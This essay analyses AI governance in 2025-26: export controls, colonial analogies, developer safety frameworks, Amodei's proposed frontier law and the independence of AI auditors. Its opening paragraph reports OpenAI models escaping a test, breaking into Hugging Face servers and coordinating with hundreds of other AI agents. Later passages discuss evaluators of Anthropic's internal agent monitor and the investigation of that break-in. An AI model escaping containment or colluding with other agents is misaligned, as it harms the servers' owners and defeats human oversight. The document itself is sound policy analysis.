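The government's concern about hacking is well founded, and the danger is not limited to one company. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos at finding software flaws by May 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy cites the incident to show the value of openness, because OpenAI and the researchers published detailed reports within about six weeks, but the incident is at least as good an argument for testing models before release.

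People have also misused weaker models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The report deserves some credence because Anthropic admitted that its safeguards had failed, although the company also sells AI for cyber defence. The attack supports the government's fear of misuse, but it gives less support to the American framework, which leaves out open models that attackers can use if they cannot get closed ones.

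The danger with chips is smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, some of them to China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could only estimate that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024.

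Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. Nvidia profits when export controls are looser, so his statement does little to weaken the case for the controls.

Smuggling is a reason to inspect data centres, track particular shipments, and set security standards that companies must meet to exceed the quotas. It is a weaker reason to impose a quota on all of Portugal.

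A cautious assessor with no selfish motive would also set a high threshold here. When a colonial ruler left too early, most of the victims were inside the territory, whereas a model that can attack power stations endangers people in countries that never asked for it. Suppose premature release does 18 units of harm, because outsiders suffer too, and wrongful delay does 2. A disinterested assessor would release the model only when the chance of safe use was above 18/(18 + 2), or 0.9. This argument doesn't rely on Mill's exception for "backward" societies, since he allowed power to be used over anyone to prevent harm to others.

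The delays were also short by colonial standards. Anthropic's models were under export controls for eighteen days, and the broad launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed by about twelve. But AI changes faster than constitutions do. If a developer releases a new model every ninety days, an organisation that gets each one thirty days late is one model behind for a third of the time.

A head start also helps only the defenders who get it. Protect Democracy points out that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, although other companies and governments rely on much of the software these developers maintain.

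### Dominance as a declared aim

Trump has stated the government's stake, so the critics don't have to infer it. In July 2025 he ordered officials to promote exports of American AI in order to "secure our continued technological dominance" (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). In the June 2026 order he named national security and "our global AI dominance" together in one sentence. An assessor with both aims can restrict a foreign competitor to preserve its own dominance while sincerely citing national security.

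The choice of the NSA makes the concern more serious. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review period gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive as well as defensive uses. The NSA, which breaks into foreign computers, therefore decides which models qualify for a period when the US government has them and foreign defenders do not. No public evidence shows that the NSA has abused this position. It also probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, which makes it hard to replace, as informed assessors often are.

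Favouritism at home is another worry. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that, with no published rules, officials could secretly give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a company while approving its competitor. The paper does not allege that either has happened. The centre has long opposed Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, which makes the rest of its argument more believable.

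Anthropic had particular reason to suspect its assessor. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and the two were fighting in court when the June directive arrived. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the Treasury secretary. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had money to lose from a scandal, though it also builds its own models. The government then asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to limit GPT-5.6. This makes revenge an unlikely explanation for the whole policy, but does not rule it out as a reason for the ninety minutes.

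Withholding models also has drawbacks for the United States. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

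In the threshold model, it is not obvious whether B (the value of continued control) is positive or negative. Control gives officials influence and first use of the models, but their country's companies lose sales. When the government held Anthropic's models back from paying customers, it acted against one of its declared interests, which is some evidence that it thought the danger was real. Slowing Chinese developers does much less harm to its interests, so there is more reason to doubt that the remote-access rule is purely about security.

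### How far the comparison with empire goes

One objection to any colonial comparison is that a seller may refuse to sell. The International Court of Justice took roughly that view in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), holding that a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. It found that the American embargo on Nicaragua did not break the customary rule against intervening in other countries' affairs, though it did break a treaty of friendship between the two. By this reasoning, Poland has no general right to Nvidia's chips. Nyerere's remark about the stolen jacket does not apply, because nobody took the chips from Poland.

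In *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, wrote that a formally independent state could still have its economic system, "and thus its political policy", "directed from outside". Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) applied a similar idea to technology, arguing that American companies' control of software, hardware and networks gives the United States imperial power over poorer countries. The later American offer to double a country's chip quota if it aligned its export controls with those of the United States is close to what Nkrumah and Kwet feared.

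In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this kind of power without calling it colonial. They explain that when a network many states need passes through places one state controls, that state can coerce the others by watching what goes through or cutting them off. Their account fits the facts of 2025 and 2026 better than empire does, because it explains why rich allies such as Britain were exposed as well as former colonies, and it does not imply that Washington governs anyone.

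Still, the United States has restricted more than its own goods. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines, and American export law covers many foreign products made with American technology. On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said that using certain chips from the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about risk. A government that tells a third country not to use a Chinese chip is claiming some authority over that country's choices.

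Renzo's account of colonialism as damage to a community's capacity to shape its future helps distinguish these cases. A refusal to sell leaves a country free to make other plans. Cutting off access after its banks and hospitals have come to rely on a model disrupts plans it has already made, and forbidding alternatives limits the plans it can make. Neither comes close to ruling the country, which keeps its own parliament, courts and army. The United States also cannot keep the country's people untrained, as Britain could in Tanganyika, although a shortage of chips makes it harder to train AI engineers.

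Unlike colonies, countries can also look elsewhere. After the June cut-off, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign governments might conclude they should not build their future on American AI, and leaders at that month's G7 summit discussed "tech sovereignty". China's open models are the most readily available substitute. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, warns that China gives them away to sell the technology around them and "own the dependency". But a country that has downloaded such a model can keep running it on its own computers even if Beijing objects, whereas Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 on the day of the cut-off.

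## AI developers as judges of their own models and of their rivals

The company that built an AI model, rather than a government, usually decides whether the model is ready for use. These companies have also begun to propose tests that their competitors' models should have to pass. A few also consider whether a model might have interests of its own, which would make it a ward in the full sense. A developer usually gains by passing its own model early, and may gain by making the tests for competitors hard to pass. If models have interests, the developer also gains by finding reasons to keep them at work.

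### Frameworks the companies write for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names dangerous abilities and describes the protections needed for a model that has them. The criteria in these frameworks are far more specific than "stable government". One typical threshold is whether a model could seriously help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite its framework.

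Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, modeled its safety levels on those used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025 it applied a stricter level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's weapons threshold. This decision went against Anthropic's commercial interest, since the protections cost money and annoy some customers. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had revised the policy so that this level no longer required security against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole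 industry should do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. If a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it publicly announces the change and judges that doing so would not add much to the overall risk.

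The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model without extra protections could cause severe harm. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI leave outside testing largely to their own discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI as using it "when available and feasible".

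OpenAI's clause about competitors is defensible because holding back a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But it ties the standard to the least careful developer, and if several companies adopted such a clause, each could cite another's lapse to justify its own. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to lower the standard, whereas a colonial ruler had a reason to raise it.

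The threshold model gives an idea of how far a developer's stake could move its verdict. In the earlier example of a dangerous model, with harms of 18 for premature release and 2 for wrongful delay, the disinterested threshold was 0.9. Now let release be worth G to the developer, and suppose it counts only a fraction f of the harm from premature release, because most of that harm falls on strangers. It will release the model when 18f(1 − p) < 2p + G, which means when

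p > (18f − G)/(18f + 2).

If G is 4 and the developer counts all of the harm (f = 1), the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the developer counts only a third of the harm, the threshold falls to 0.25. These numbers are invented, but they show why a conscientious company with a large stake may be less dangerous than one that ignores other people's losses. Fear of scandal and laws that make developers pay for damage both raise f.

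When developers release a model, the public at least knows about it. Developers also decide how much their models may do inside the company with little supervision, and outsiders seldom hear about those decisions unless something goes wrong, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relay a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to think otherwise, so their view deserves weight. But a company can still use an unreleased model for research, so it gives up less than it seems to by judging the model unsafe to release. A decision to stop using the model internally would be stronger evidence.

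### A law for every frontier developer

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that rules requiring only transparency were no longer enough. On 30 November, he outlined a law with five elements in a further essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI*, a two-part newsletter article on the essay (Parekh, 2026).

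| Proposal | What developers would have to do | How it might affect Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Modest cost, since it already assesses its models |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or licensed testers; the government could block release or training | Could stop its own models, but would also protect it from unexplained orders |
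| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly an employee's access | Little extra cost, since it has already begun |
| Waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Slower research |
| Capability thresholds | Match gains in ability with gains in safety and security, or face a block on training or deployment | An advantage if its safety work is ahead of its competitors' |

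David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry, or its leading firms, bending regulation to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually worked this way, and that established firms often used it to keep newcomers out.

Sacks argues, as VandeHei and Allen report it, that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million would spend half. Sacks added that such rules would not work at all for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves.

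The strength of this objection depends on which developers Congress decides to cover. Sacks had a stronger case in October, against a leaked draft bill written by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023. As Sacks said, a fixed threshold would eventually cover many firms that are nowhere near the frontier, because computing gets cheaper. A law that covered only the few leading developers would largely answer him, provided somebody kept the threshold up to date.

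VandeHei and Allen mention the reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a fair point about danger, but it makes Sacks's worry more serious, because rules covering those models would fall on small firms.

Sacks also has an interest in the outcome, because he is a venture capitalist and venture capital does better when new companies face fewer rules. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants developers disciplined by product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, rather than by official approvals. That would stop Anthropic from writing its competitors' rules, but each company would still certify its own models. Liability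 raises f in the formula above, but only up to what the company can pay, and a bankrupt developer could not compensate the victims of a pandemic.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with a safety law should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas. A company that wanted only to shut out competitors would have little reason to ask for either policy, since both add to its own legal risk.

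### The draft that leaked

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's October draft as too weak. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

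In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of Congress, and might have made a dangerous model harder to stop. He thought it read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

Sacks and Hashim could both be right. A low bar for counting as a frontier company burdens small firms, and a high bar for government intervention protects large ones. An established company might want both bars. It might also have an honourable reason to want the high one, because in June it received an order that gave it ninety minutes to comply.

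Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language, left out some of what the company wanted, and did not include Amodei's ideas about slowing development because they were too new. Mowshowitz answered that a company shows what it would accept by circulating a bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes.

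Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed letting the government block any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", even if the risk was not imminent. The confidential draft differed from the public essay, much as Osmeña and Quezon's private demands differed from their public ones. The order of events favors Anthropic, because the stronger proposal came later and answered some of the critics. The text Anthropic now gives to lawmakers would be better evidence of what it wants than either document.

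### What the proposals would cost Anthropic

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The November proposals and the steps that came with them are harder to explain as capture if they are expensive for Anthropic.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, to safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" when American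 developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Others think the steps would achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. In his model, keeping a 14-day wait in place as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so the two results are not independent. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic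 is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer left him almost speechless.

Despite these criticisms, the steps may still have been a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Losing six weeks can hurt a company in a close race even if it hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives. The loss to the company matters more than the effect on timing as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

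There are other reasons to doubt that the loss was large. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the news as a disaster. Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top" also implies that Anthropic recovers some of the loss. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and customers sometimes respond similarly.

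Anthropic also accepts 14 days for itself while asking for 60 to 90 in a law that binds everyone. This is consistent with a company trying to hold back its competitors, but also with a sincere one that fears falling behind less careful developers. The details of the law would be better evidence of its motive. If officials compared each new model with the best in the field, only the leader would have to wait, and others could catch up. If they compared it with the same company's previous model, everyone would have to wait and the leader would stay ahead.

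The choice of standard deserves the same scrutiny. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models whose safeguards don't match their abilities. According to Parekh, he now prefers blocking models because it rewards safety work. That rule would also favour developers with strong safety teams, and Anthropic believes it has one, whereas a computing limit would restrict Anthropic however good its safeguards were. Amodei may be right that his preferred rule encourages safety work, but Lifland, who doesn't sell a model, prefers the computing limit.

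Anthropic's competitors partly agreed with its plan. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on AI's abilities that would rise only as developers proved their safeguards, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Their support makes it less likely that the plan serves Anthropic alone. But all of these companies are established and would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Parekh points out that OpenAI's proposal specifies no government role or enforcement.

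OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help but warned that developers could game the measure. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but Pachocki himself said it is hard to compare between companies.

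Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. This seems the right response to the charge of regulatory capture. Lawmakers can use what the companies know about the danger and still have people who do not compete with them set the thresholds. Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's proposals and wants a longer waiting period than Amodei does. Lifland's position is better evidence for those proposals than Altman's agreement.

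### If the model is the ward

A smaller, mostly philosophical body of work considers whether a mistaken verdict could wrong an AI system, and not only harm people. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have morally important interests, and that companies should begin to assess this. They do not claim that any existing system qualifies. One of them, Kyle Fish, works on the subject at Anthropic. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Long, Patrick Butlin and others had compared AI systems with leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness at the time and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

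If a model did have interests, its developer would be badly placed to judge them, because it owns the model, sells the model's work and designs the tests. It also controls the training, which can make a model claim or deny that it has feelings. Even without such training, a model that has learnt from human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit, interviewed Claude Opus 4 about its welfare before the model's release in 2025, and warned that the model's answers were not reliable evidence. The Pearce Commission could ask Rhodesians what they wanted because Smith's government had not determined their preferences.

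Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) argued that if a being had the moral standing of a person, it would be wrong to design it to want to serve, even if it never complained. They had earlier argued that people would owe such a being more than they owe a stranger, because they had made it and shaped its character. This partly answers the objection that Nyerere's jacket analogy is irrelevant because a developer takes nothing from its model.

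Anthropic has come close to stating a readiness condition for its own models. It says in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. It sets no date, and Anthropic itself decides when trust has grown. It also acknowledges that competition and lack of time affect how it treats these questions. Its caution has a good justification apart from profit, since nobody can yet reliably verify what a model will do unsupervised, and a mistake would harm strangers. Supervision could therefore be right even if the model had interests.

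Other writers deny that an AI system can be a ward, or that anyone should build one that can be. Joanna Bryson, in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), argued that robots are tools for which their owners are fully responsible, and that it would be a mistake to build machines to which people owed anything. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person", and that there was no evidence that existing systems were conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule it out in ordinary computers.

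Suleyman's company sells AI as a tool, so his verdict suits its business. But a company can also profit from hinting that its model has feelings, because customers may grow attached to it. Bryson and Seth do not have that commercial stake, and they may well be right about present systems. If they are, keeping a model under supervision for too long harms only the people who could have used it.

### One evaluator for three weeks

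Outsiders have made more progress in checking whether developers are careful. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that people are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose regular audits of a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models, with four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, as the League's commissioners relied on Britain. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues rate the best existing practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models and would gain work if the proposal were adopted, though this does not make their criticism of self-assessment less sound.

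Most outside evaluators have tested models through an ordinary remote connection, without seeing how the developer uses them. Embedded assessment gives evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two cases. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several problems the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

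At OpenAI the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could review in six days, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The visit was even shorter than the one to Ruanda-Urundi that Belgium complained about, though the evaluators at OpenAI had only one past event to investigate.

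Since then both companies have promised to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, that evaluators see what employees doing similar work can see, and that the company explain any refusal. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body, and later to government if nobody dealt with them.

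These terms would prevent a company from hiding a finding, as British officials could hide their own doubts about Iraq, but would not force the company to act on it. A board may be more independent than the managers, but it also has a duty to a company that profits from its models.

### Who pays, selects and dismisses the evaluator

Two sets of rules go beyond voluntary promises. Illinois's SB 315 of 2026, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with it. The law also requires them to publish a safety framework, which they write themselves. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. The code makes exceptions, including for a developer that searched early and could not find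 a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds developers that do not sign.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI | Mainly METR's donors | The developer, by invitation | The developer, by withdrawing access |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next year |
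| EU code of practice | Normally the developer | The developer | The developer, if it can find another qualified evaluator |
| US national bank examiners | The banks, through fees to a federal agency | The agency | The agency |

In Illinois and the EU, developers can therefore choose and replace their assessors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the audit experiment. Anthropic's October draft would also have let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". That condition would rule out a bonus for passing a model, but an evaluator who wanted next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

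METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR can do little of this work without access, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can invite another evaluator. Its reports could still be entirely honest. It found previously unknown problems at Anthropic, which suggests it was not trying to please the company.

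To address several of these weaknesses, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a separate body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

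According to Parekh, Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American national banks pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency that sends its own examiners, and a bank cannot dismiss an examiner who finds bad loans. But before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank could sometimes change its regulator by changing its legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office in 2010. A licensing system for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if developers could choose among the licensed firms, so the licensing agency would need to assign evaluators as well as approve them.
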